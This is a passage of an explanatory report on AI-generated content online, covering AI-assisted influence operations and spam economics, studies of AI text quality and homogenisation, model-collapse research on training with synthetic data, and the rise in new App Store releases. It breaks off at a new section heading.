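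An Iranian network exposed at the same time also tried to gain credibility through established outlets. It used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The tactic addresses what Ben Nimmo, who investigates these operations for OpenAI, described to LAist in 2024 as operators' main problem. AI helps them produce and translate more material, he said, but it doesn't get that material in front of people in a credible way.

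These cases may understate the problem. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, and it says that China's strategy emphasises open models running on local machines. Also, the most successful operations may be the ones that nobody has caught. As CyberScoop notes, OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of campaigns against data centres, since it needs to build them. But that would have given it a reason to exaggerate the foreign role in the opposition, and it reported that the role was small.

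No good evidence supports the claim that a single director coordinates automated accounts. Russia, Iran and China have no obvious reason to carry out an American plan, and even China's operations aren't all run by one office. The group that posted about data centres was probably a contractor for provincial governments.

### What the money explains

After X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically, Bier gave a simpler explanation for most fake accounts. Most of them posted bland commentary about AI to gain followers, and their operators hoped AI companies would pay them for promotion, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. "99.99% of spam on X is economically-motivated," Bier wrote. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each one, which suggests that the spam is profitable.

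Bier's 99.99 percent is probably a figure of speech. In August 2026, X announced it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. If all of them were political, his figure would require about two billion spam accounts in total. But only about 200 of the farm's accounts had posted about data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, and X didn't say what the others were doing. They may have been commercial spam or accounts kept in reserve for later campaigns.

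Cheap generation makes such spam profitable even when almost all of it fails. Suppose a Facebook page pays 2 cents for each AI image and earns 10 cents from Facebook per thousand views. A thousand images cost $20, which a single image with 200,000 views would cover even if nobody saw the other 999. If a human artist charged $20 an image, the same thousand would need 200 million views to cover their cost. At the assumed rate of 10 cents per thousand views, the Facebook post from 2023 with 40 million views would have earned $4,000.

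Hidden advertising can work the same way. Novaknown found Reddit upvotes on sale for 2 cents each and estimated that about 40 cents' worth can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots tend to quote. If each sale of the product brings $20 in profit, one sale for every 50 planted posts covers the cost of the votes. If Reddit cancels half the votes and the seller must buy twice as many, the seller needs one sale for every 25 posts. The seller also has to pay for accounts and text, but these costs would have to be many times higher to make the scheme unattractive.

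Ordinary users face a similar incentive. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) analysed 872,469 LinkedIn posts published between June 2025 and February 2026. Undisclosed AI use was associated with more reactions and comments, and with more frequent posting. AI may not have caused the extra engagement, because ambitious users may both adopt AI sooner and promote themselves better. But users who see AI posts doing well have a reason to copy them, even if no one tells them to.

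Accounts run for money can also look like political manipulation. In November 2025, when X began showing which countries accounts operate from, a pro-Trump account with 390,000 followers turned out to be in Morocco and an anti-Trump one with nearly a million in Austria, according to Fowler. A foreign government that wanted to divide Americans might run both kinds of account, but unconnected people who had noticed that American politics attracts a large audience might run them too. Some owners may be Americans living abroad.

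Platforms influence what spammers make, because they decide which posts to promote and pay for. A believer could call this coordination, but careless incentives explain it better than a secret plan to replace people does, since the platforms publish their payment rules and spend money fighting the resulting spam. For example, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X now uses its Grok model to remove engagement-begging accounts from its revenue-sharing programme.

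### How to tell a plan from a shared incentive

Similar posts, like the "i hate texting" ones, are weak evidence of coordination by themselves, so investigators look for coincidences that copying wouldn't easily produce. OpenAI linked two groups of X accounts because they interacted repeatedly and had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. The accounts that quoted it had all appeared in late 2025 and had few or no followers. This is good evidence that one operator controlled that network, but it isn't evidence about the rest of X.

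The full theory needs evidence that connects many such networks. This could be payments from one source to operators in different countries, orders that several networks followed, or servers shared by networks that pretend to be enemies. If a large amount of slop lost money for years, that would also be hard to explain unless someone was secretly paying for it.

If people are instead responding separately to the same rewards, the spam should change when the rewards change. X provided a partial test in January 2026, when it cut off "InfoFi" apps, which rewarded users for posting about cryptocurrency projects and had attracted a lot of AI spam. Several of the products shut down immediately, according to the OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash* (2026). The shutdowns show that the businesses depended on X, but only a count of spam before and after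 the ban would show how much of it the rewards had caused.

A platform could run a better test by suspending creator payments in some countries and keeping them in others. If slop from the countries without payments fell sharply, the payments were probably driving it. If it continued at the same rate, the operators must have had another source of income, and investigators could look for whoever was paying them.

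## Whether AI-written text makes the web worse to read

AI-written pages are on average more cheerful than human-written ones and slightly more similar to one another in meaning. In a check of American newspaper articles, the AI-written ones were about eight times as likely to contain an invented claim. But the main study of whether AI has made the web as a whole less accurate checked too few pages to tell.

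A page can be worse to read because it is false, unsourced, padded, repetitive, uniform in style or falsely cheerful, and it can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a weather report that a model writes from good data may be dull but accurate, and a lively, original article may contain an invented quotation. Readers may also lose trust in accurate pages because they suspect AI wrote them.

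### Six complaints tested on new web pages

Dolezal and colleagues estimated that about 35 percent of new sites contained AI text by mid-2025. They also used their Internet Archive samples to test six common complaints about AI text. For each of 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025, they calculated AI's share of the text and a measure of each fault, then checked whether the two rose and fell together. They also asked American adults whether they agreed with each complaint.

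| Complaint | Measure | Correlation with AI share (ρ) | p-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas are less varied | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
| False claims are more common | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicted | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
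| Articles link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Pages are longer and say less | How far a compression program can shrink the text | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means two things don't rise or fall together. The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship. The researchers required a p-value below 0.05, and only the correlations for the first two complaints met that threshold.

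A majority believed each of the six. The published percentages for false claims contain an error, because they add up to 110 (75.1 agreeing, 14.3 neutral and 20.6 disagreeing). The copy of the paper on Dolezal and colleagues' own website has the same figures. If 20.6 is a misprint for 10.6, the total is 100. If 75.1 is wrong instead, it should be 65.1, which is still a majority.

About 300 people answered each question. The survey may overstate concern, because every statement described a harm and people tend to agree with survey statements. Among those with an opinion, 88 percent of infrequent AI users agreed with the complaints, compared with 76 percent of regular users. Regular users may know better what AI writing is like, or they may be more forgiving of a tool they chose to use.

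### How much the two positive results show

Thirty-three monthly data points can't show that AI caused either change. AI's share of new pages grew over the period, so anything else that grew would correlate with it too. If the Internet Archive had gradually saved more shop pages, for example, the sample would have become more cheerful whoever wrote them. The p-values are also calculated as if each month were independent of the last, which exaggerates the evidence when both series drift upwards. A stricter test would compare the changes from one month to the next.

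Comparing AI pages directly with human ones avoids some of this problem. Pages with AI text averaged 0.70 for positivity, and the others averaged 0.34. If AI causes that difference, raising the share of new pages with AI text from zero to 35 percent would noticeably lift the average for new pages, from 0.34 to about 0.47. But AI text is more common on .com pages, and marketing copy is cheerful even when people write it. The researchers also judged tone from only the first 500 characters of each page, where writers are most likely to be welcoming readers.

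AI-written pages are only slightly more alike in meaning than human-written ones. The researchers compared pages using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Similarity scores range from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Pairs of AI pages scored 0.070 on average, which is 33 percent higher than the 0.053 for pairs of human pages, but both scores are close to 0. Even when AI writes 35 percent of pages, only about 12 percent of pairs consist of two AI pages. If mixed pairs are no more alike than human pairs, average similarity across the whole sample rises by only about 4 percent. This is weak evidence that the range of views online is shrinking.

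Similarity scores can also change with the length of the texts. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words, then to longer extracts of up to 150. With two of three embedding models, the longer extracts looked much more alike, although they came from the same comments. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more uniform after ChatGPT, but this finding disappeared once Liu and Shu accounted for length. On two technical Stack Exchange sites, answers also seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT, but only because they had become longer.

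Dolezal and colleagues used a model designed to compare sentences, which is safer than the one behind Liu's original result. But Liu and Shu found one model of this type to be sensitive to length, and Dolezal and colleagues don't describe any adjustment for length, so their result on meaning could partly reflect differences in page length.

### Why the four negative results don't settle the matter

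With 33 data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to pass the researchers' test. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more often than not. The result for style, 0.24, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, which includes the 0.47 the researchers found for meaning. The study therefore can't show that pages became more alike in meaning but not in style.

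Some of the measures also don't match the complaints well. Two pages can share a formula such as "it's not just X, it's Y" but have few three-character sequences in common, because the other words differ. A compression program shortens repeated strings of characters, so it won't detect a point repeated in different words. The link count included every link in the body of a page, so ten links to the publisher's own products would look like good sourcing. The researchers also chose each page's longest paragraph to represent it, which can't show repetition elsewhere on the page.

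The test of accuracy is the weakest of the six. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against them. Each person checked five pages. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* gives a total of roughly 250 pages, which is fewer than eight pages, or at most about 38 claims, a month. Suppose 5 percent of claims on human pages and 10 percent on AI pages are false. As AI's share of pages rose from zero to 35 percent, the expected number of false claims in a month's sample would rise from 1.9 to 2.6, a change that chance variation would easily hide.

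The test also counted only claims that evidence contradicted. If a page contains an invented quotation from a small-town shopkeeper, a checker will probably find no evidence for or against it and mark it "Not Enough Evidence". Jonas Dolezal acknowledged to 404 Media that AI could be adding claims that nobody can verify.

### How often AI-written pages are wrong

Checking AI and human articles separately gives better evidence on accuracy. For their audit of American newspapers, Russell and colleagues reviewed 100 articles that their detector had classed as AI-generated and 100 it had classed as human. They found at least one hallucinated claim (a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the source material) in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. Typical errors were fabricated quotes and incorrect statistics and dates.

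Only five human-written articles had such errors, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about three to twenty. Some of the gap may also arise because small papers use AI more and may have fewer editors to catch anyone's mistakes. The articles date from the summer of 2025, so newer models may do better. Still, a difference this large is hard to attribute entirely to these factors, and it shows that many publishers weren't catching the errors before publication.

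Human-written articles probably still accounted for most of those with hallucinated claims, even though any given AI-generated article was far more likely to contain one. At the rates in the audit, 1,000 newspaper articles would include 909 human-written ones, about 45 of them with a hallucinated claim, and 52 AI-generated ones, about 21 of them with one. The other 39 would mix AI and human writing, and the researchers didn't check their accuracy.

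The summaries that Google shows above its search results don't always match the pages they cite. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) broke these summaries into single claims and compared each with the cited pages, which didn't support about 11 percent of the claims. The pages were 2.6 times as likely to omit an unsupported claim as to contradict it, so many of these claims may be true but come from somewhere else. Some may also have come from cited social media posts that the researchers didn't collect. If those posts supported every claim that might have come from them, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3 percent.

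### Whether AI makes people write alike

Experiments give stronger evidence than the web samples that AI makes writing more similar, because researchers can decide who gets AI help. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people wrote short stories, some with ideas from a model. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), the ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Liu and Shu remeasured 293 of the stories with three embedding models and found the increase in similarity with all three. One common statistical correction reversed the effect, but they attribute this to a flaw in the correction. Someone who reads many of these stories therefore gets less variety, even though each story may be better.

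AI editing can also change what a writer means. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked three models to revise 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, using an expert's feedback. The students' own revisions had been small and moved the essays in many directions. The models made larger changes and moved the essays in a common direction, even when told only to correct grammar. One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

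The same researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use a model. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took no side, and heavy users more often said their essays were less creative and not in their own voice. This evidence is weaker because the researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write.

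AI text doesn't have to be uniform. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes AI fiction, written from complex prompts that included individual biographies, that was more varied within each genre than human fiction. A request for "a blog post about dog food" gives the model much less detail. Bulk publishers have little reason to write a detailed prompt for every page, so the web may get the more uniform kind of AI writing even though models can produce more varied text.

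### Who benefits

People writing in a second language may benefit most from AI help. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compared published papers with a collection of US scientific writing and found that AI was narrowing the language gap between countries. This can help a good researcher whose awkward English would otherwise put off reviewers. But as the paper acknowledges, it also homogenises writing by moving everyone towards the same American style.

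*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) studies the traces that an author's native language leaves in scientific abstracts. These traces were already weaker in abstracts written after LLMs arrived. When a model rewrote the abstracts, the traces weakened by more than they had differed between earlier and later periods. The researchers treat the effect of rewriting as an upper limit, because authors don't usually have a model rewrite everything. Losing these traces matters little to a reader who only wants the findings, but it matters more in a memoir or an essay.

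Dolezal and colleagues also mention summaries of complicated documents and translation into languages with little online material, though they didn't measure either benefit. For someone who can't read the original, a slightly stilted translation is better than none. AI text is most common on the least-linked sites, which Visokay and colleagues describe as mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. If the owner of a dog-walking service would otherwise have written a confusing page, or none, a bland but clear one is an improvement. Studies that compare AI pages with existing human pages miss this benefit, because they can't include the human pages that were never written.

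### Whether readers can tell, and what suspicion costs

Most people are poor at recognising AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing. In another study it cites, readers of poetry did worse than chance and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, covers a study in which university lecturers did a little better with academic texts, recognising 57 percent of the AI texts and 64 percent of the human ones.

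Experience makes a large difference to how well people recognise AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that these users detect it accurately. They noticed safe, unsurprising prose, too much explanation, and conclusions that repeated the main points in an optimistic tone. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), an informed reader correctly judged 108 of 120 scientific introductions. This result covers only one reader and one kind of text, but it shows that AI writing can be recognisable even in a formal genre.

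Less experienced readers will often suspect the wrong writer. If a reader with the lecturers' accuracy looked at 100 web pages, 24 of them containing AI text, they would suspect about 14 of those 24 and about 27 of the 76 human-written pages. About two out of three of their suspicions would be wrong.

AI detectors can make this unfairness worse, especially for second-language writers. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers wrote without AI. Of these essays, 89 were flagged as AI-written by at least one detector, and 18 were flagged by all seven. Newer detectors make fewer mistakes.

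Labels would reduce the guessing, but they can also reduce trust in honest publishers. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated AI-labelled headlines as less accurate even when they were correct, apparently because readers assumed that no person had supervised the work. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It also cites a study in which detailed disclosures made news readers check sources more often but reduced trust and subscriptions.

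*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of British adults. AI labels made information about a policy seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but they had no significant effect on support for the policy or on concern about online misinformation.

Some distrust of labelled articles is reasonable, given the error rate Russell and colleagues found. But a label usually doesn't distinguish an article that a model invented from one that a reporter researched and a model tidied up, so both lose trust. A publisher that doesn't disclose its use of AI avoids losing trust unless someone finds out. This may be one reason only 7 of 200 AI-flagged newspaper articles disclosed any use of AI, although surveys that Russell and colleagues cite show that most Americans want to know.

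Some readers would object to AI text even if it were accurate, varied and clearly labelled. In *An AI-generated internet is boring actually*, Broderick (2026) argues that posts matter because they reflect what other people care about. On this view, a feed made entirely by AI would have "no real social value", and people might eventually stop logging on. None of the measures that Dolezal and colleagues used could detect this loss. Human web traffic grew in 2025, but most of what people read online still came from other people.

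## Whether AI models get worse by training on AI text

Training on AI text can make a model worse, but the severe damage in experiments has mostly come from replacing human text with AI text, not from mixing the two. Developers keep their human text, and many now train on AI text deliberately, with good results when they choose it carefully. The gradual loss of rare words, facts and styles is a more realistic danger than a sudden breakdown, and it is harder to detect.

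The worry is that developers will train new models on web pages written by earlier models, and that the new models will then write more pages that are used for training. Repeating this loop can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. About 24 percent of crawled pages already contain AI text, and Visokay and colleagues note that the crawlable web is a main source of training text.

### How small errors build up

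The simplest case involves numbers instead of words. A researcher can draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, using the mean and variance (a measure of spread) that make the sample most probable. The researcher then draws 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, discards the old ones, and repeats the process.

The fitted variance tends to be slightly too small, because it measures distances from the sample's own mean, which is closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean is. With n numbers per round, each fit multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/n on average, so after t rounds:

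expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 numbers per round, the expected variance falls to 90 percent of the original after 10 rounds and about 37 percent after 100. With a million numbers per round, the expected variance would take a million rounds to fall to about 37 percent.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average shrinkage, but random errors still multiply from round to round. A 10 percent fall followed by a 10 percent rise, for example, leaves 99 percent of the original. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance eventually reaches zero even with this correction.

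In text, the edges of the curve are rare words, obscure facts and unusual styles. Suppose a word makes up one in a million of the words a model writes, and the next model trains on a million words of its output. The word has a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, a model that simply copies word frequencies would never use it, and neither would any later model trained only on that model's output.

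Common words are much less likely to disappear. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated that a word appearing λ times in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k rounds. After ten rounds, that is at least 39 percent for a word that appeared five times and over 99.99 percent for one that appeared 100 times. Real language models do more than copy frequencies and can produce sentences they never saw in training, so their losses may be less permanent. But *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that the losses would be hard to notice because the remaining text can still be fluent.

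### The experiment behind the worry

Shumailov and colleagues also tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it 64-token passages from the articles, had it write the next 64 tokens of each, and fine-tuned the next model on the result. They repeated this for nine generations.

They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on AI text, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round. But these models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect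 of keeping human text.

The sample outputs were more alarming than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled paragraph about architecture. The fifth-generation model produced a list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising the models for repeating themselves made them worse.

The researchers' use of beam search probably made collapse more likely, because beam search looks for a highly probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual wording. The decline also didn't continue indefinitely. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the 2023 preprint of the same work, perplexity rose, then fell back to a plateau 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's.

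### Adding AI text instead of replacing human text

Existing text stays on the web when a company releases a new model, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. They then trained the next model either on that collection alone or on that collection and all the earlier data.

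When AI text replaced the earlier training data, errors on held-out stories grew, and an eighth-generation model wrote of "Grandma's possibilitant". When AI text was added to the earlier data, errors stayed level or fell. Those models also had more data, so the researchers ran a third version in which the training set grew just as fast but left out the original stories. Quality still declined, though more slowly. Earlier OpenAI models had written the original stories, so none of the text was human. In a separate test with images of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

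Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers, shows why accumulation helps. Suppose the original data contain T examples with d input numbers each, and random noise with variance σ² in the answers. A researcher estimates the weights, uses them to generate T new answers with fresh noise, and estimates the weights again. After n rounds, the expected error is:

- **Replacing the data:** σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n
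- **Accumulating the data:** σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When each round's data replace the previous data, every round adds the same amount of noise. When the data accumulate, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise shifts the estimate by only 1/i as much. The error depends on the square of that shift, so round i adds 1/i² as much error as the first round. The total error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first round's error.

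| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing AI-only set (approximate) | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The table gives errors relative to the first round, so a model trained only on the original examples would stay at 1. Ten rounds of real data would reduce the error to about 0.1 if T were much larger than d. In this example, accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but adding the AI data still produces a larger error than leaving them out.

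### Why researchers still disagree

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is much more pessimistic. It finds that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can be harmed more when synthetic data differ substantially from real data. One of its comparisons keeps the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one.

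This result and the one from Gerstgrasser and colleagues can both be right, because they use different definitions of collapse. Here it means that a model does worse than it would have done with real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean that errors grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one image experiment, errors doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

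Mathematical guarantees also depend on assumptions that may not hold for language models. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero, but it also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline under realistic conditions, but they do expect some rare material to disappear. Their view seems the best reading of the evidence, though how much will disappear and how fast is unclear. The loss would probably affect small languages, minority groups and specialised subjects most, since they have less text to begin with.

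### Models that learn from one another

The web contains text from many models, not just successive versions of one. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) reports an experiment with three copies of a small model, two fine-tuned on different sets of science questions and one on school mathematics. Over 15 rounds, each trained on a mixture of its original data and text from all three. The models improved at one another's subjects, because the AI text contained information that some of them lacked, but their performance also became more alike.

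Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models and retrained them on their pooled output for ten rounds. A single model did best at first because it had the most data, but deteriorated quickly. Four models had the best average performance over the ten rounds. The 16 models started badly and improved. Diversity still helped when the researchers replaced 10 percent of the AI text with real text in each round.

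These models were very small, and most of the tests by Hodel and West replaced the human text completely. Commercial models also share much of their training data, so a web filled by ten companies' models may be less varied than one filled by ten models trained on separate data.

### AI text that developers make on purpose

Developers now routinely use models to produce synthetic training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one large project, Nemotron-CC, a model rephrased two trillion tokens of web text. Rephrasing differs from the feared loop because each new text takes its facts from an existing page, and the model mostly changes how they are presented.

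*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compared more than 1,000 models trained on different mixtures of web text and AI-generated text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy at predicting text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text. Models trained only on textbook-style material that AI wrote from scratch did notably worse, as did many trained on mixtures containing it, much as the theory of model collapse predicts. The study covered only one round of training, so it can't show what happens when successive models train on the output of earlier ones.

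Niklaus and colleagues had models turn web pages into mathematics problems, tables, tutorials, and questions and answers. They trained new models on the results and scored them on 12 standard tests.

| Format | AI text only | Half AI text, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

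The best ordinary web collection scored 13.77. Scores peaked when AI text made up 60 to 80 percent of the mixture, about twice the share that worked best for Kang and colleagues. The choice of test may explain part of the difference, since problem-and-answer text is good practice for standard tests but less useful for predicting varied human writing. Models trained on the AI formats did worse on some common-sense tests than those trained on web text.

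The variety of the generated text mattered more than how reliably a model followed instructions when writing it. One of the models that rewrote pages as mathematics problems followed its instructions every time, but 115 of 1,000 outputs began with the same words. Another gave complete solutions only 68 percent of the time, but its output was more varied, and training on it produced better models.

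None of this shows that the AI text already on the web is good for training. A developer making synthetic training data can choose the source pages, instructions and proportions, while a thousand articles that a spammer generates from one prompt may have much of the repetition that Niklaus and colleagues found harmful. *How to Synthesize Text Data Without Model Collapse?* reports that models did worse as the share of synthetic text in their training data rose.

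### Whether filtering can keep AI text out

Developers can try to remove AI text before training. Suppose 24 of every 100 pages contain AI text, and a detector catches 72 percent of them but wrongly flags 4.5 percent of human pages. Removing every flagged page would cut AI's share from 24 to about 8 percent, but would also remove three or four human pages. That may be worthwhile unless the lost pages contain unusual material that appears nowhere else.

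Myakala and Namburi (2026), in *SynthSentry*, instead looked for signs of contamination across a whole collection, such as reduced vocabulary and missing rare phrases. In their small test, AI text didn't reduce accuracy, so they couldn't show that removing it helped. Removing more text than was AI-generated risked making the model worse.

Filtering training text for quality may matter more than identifying whether a human or an AI wrote it, since a good AI explanation can be more useful than a bad human one. Developers already filter web text for quality, and they also have copies of the web from before ChatGPT, which preserve older human writing. Those copies don't cover events since 2022, so developers need newer pages for those.

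### What the improvement of newer models shows

New models kept getting better while AI text spread across the web. This is strong evidence against the prediction that even a little AI text would ruin future models. But developers were also using more computing power, better data and better training methods, which could have hidden any harm from AI text. If those changes raised a test score by 20 points and AI text lowered it by 3, the score would still rise by 17.

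Standard tests could also miss the damage that the theory predicts. A model might become much better at mathematics and programming while losing a regional dialect or the history of a small town. A more informative experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one on web text from 2021 and the other on the same amount from 2026, then ask both about obscure facts that were already online in 2021. A third model could be trained on the 2026 text with as much AI writing as possible replaced by human writing from the same year, which would help separate the effect of AI writing from other changes in the web.

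## How many AI-built apps are released and how many are used

Developers released about twice as many new apps on Apple's App Store in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. The most detailed study of what happens to new apps after release, which covers releases up to early 2026, found that new apps as a group attracted no more use than before and that a growing share had very few users. Both findings cover new apps in general, because the stores' figures don't separate out AI-built ones, and both exclude software that people make for themselves and never publish.

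### New apps on the App Store

Apple's yearly report gives the number of apps in the store but not the number of new ones, so most news stories rely on estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. According to a New York Times article quoted in MacStories' *App Store Chaos*, Sensor Tower estimated that developers released about 600,000 new apps in 2025, up 30 percent, and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure was double that for the first half of 2025, so developers must have released about 280,000 apps in that half and 320,000 in the rest of the year.

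TweakTown's *Vibe coding is flooding the App Store with new apps* (2026) expects the number of new apps in 2026 to pass one million and break a record set in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, reports that the number of new apps per year fell by 48 percent between 2016 and 2024. If 2024 had about 460,000 new apps, 2016 had almost 890,000, so even 2025 was about a third below the old record. The recovery also began before coding agents were common. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* reports that the number had risen steadily for several years from a low of around 420,000.

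MacStories warns that Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from what it collects itself, but data from another firm, SimilarWeb, support its estimate for 2026. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used SimilarWeb's weekly copies of the App Store's catalogue to count new apps. It found 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Sensor Tower's 560,000 works out at 93,000 a month.

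Apple's own totals fit less well with Sensor Tower's figure for 2025. The store grew by about 211,000 apps that year, and Apple removed about 167,000, which together account for only about 378,000 new apps. Developers may have withdrawn many of the others themselves, or Sensor Tower's figure may be too high.

These counts make a well-known argument from 2025 out of date. In September of that year, the programmer Mike Judge published an essay called "Where's the Shovelware?" (shovelware is cheap software released in bulk). Judge argued that if AI made programmers much faster, the number of new releases should be soaring, and it wasn't. The argument was reasonable at the time, since by Sensor Tower's figures the number of new apps in the first half of 2025 was only about a fifth above the average half-year in 2024, but releases surged afterwards.

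### Why 1,000 submissions an hour doesn't mean 1,000 new apps

A much larger number comes from Apple's developer conference in June 2026. MacStories' *WWDC 2026* (2026) lists it as over 1,000 "submissions" an hour, but *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026) changes "submissions" to "apps". A thousand apps an hour would be about 8.8 million a year, nearly 15 times Sensor Tower's estimate of new apps for 2025.

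Submissions include updates and repeated attempts, so a developer whose new app is rejected three times and then accepted makes four submissions but adds one app to the store. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions for the year, or about 1,040 an hour, so the conference figure doesn't show growth either.

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) says the company rejected over 1.2 million new app submissions and nearly 800,000 updates in 2025. Adding the roughly 600,000 new apps that reached the store gives about 1.8 million new app submissions, a fifth of all submissions. Nearly all the rest must have been updates to existing apps.

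Counting submissions therefore overstates the number of new apps but understates its growth. Submissions rose by 17 percent in 2025, from 7,771,599 in 2024 according to 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*, while new apps rose by 30 percent. By spring 2026, Apple was handling more than 200,000 submissions a week, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* (2026). That was at least 15 percent above the 2025 average, while the number of new apps was 84 percent higher than a year earlier.

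### Other stores and public code

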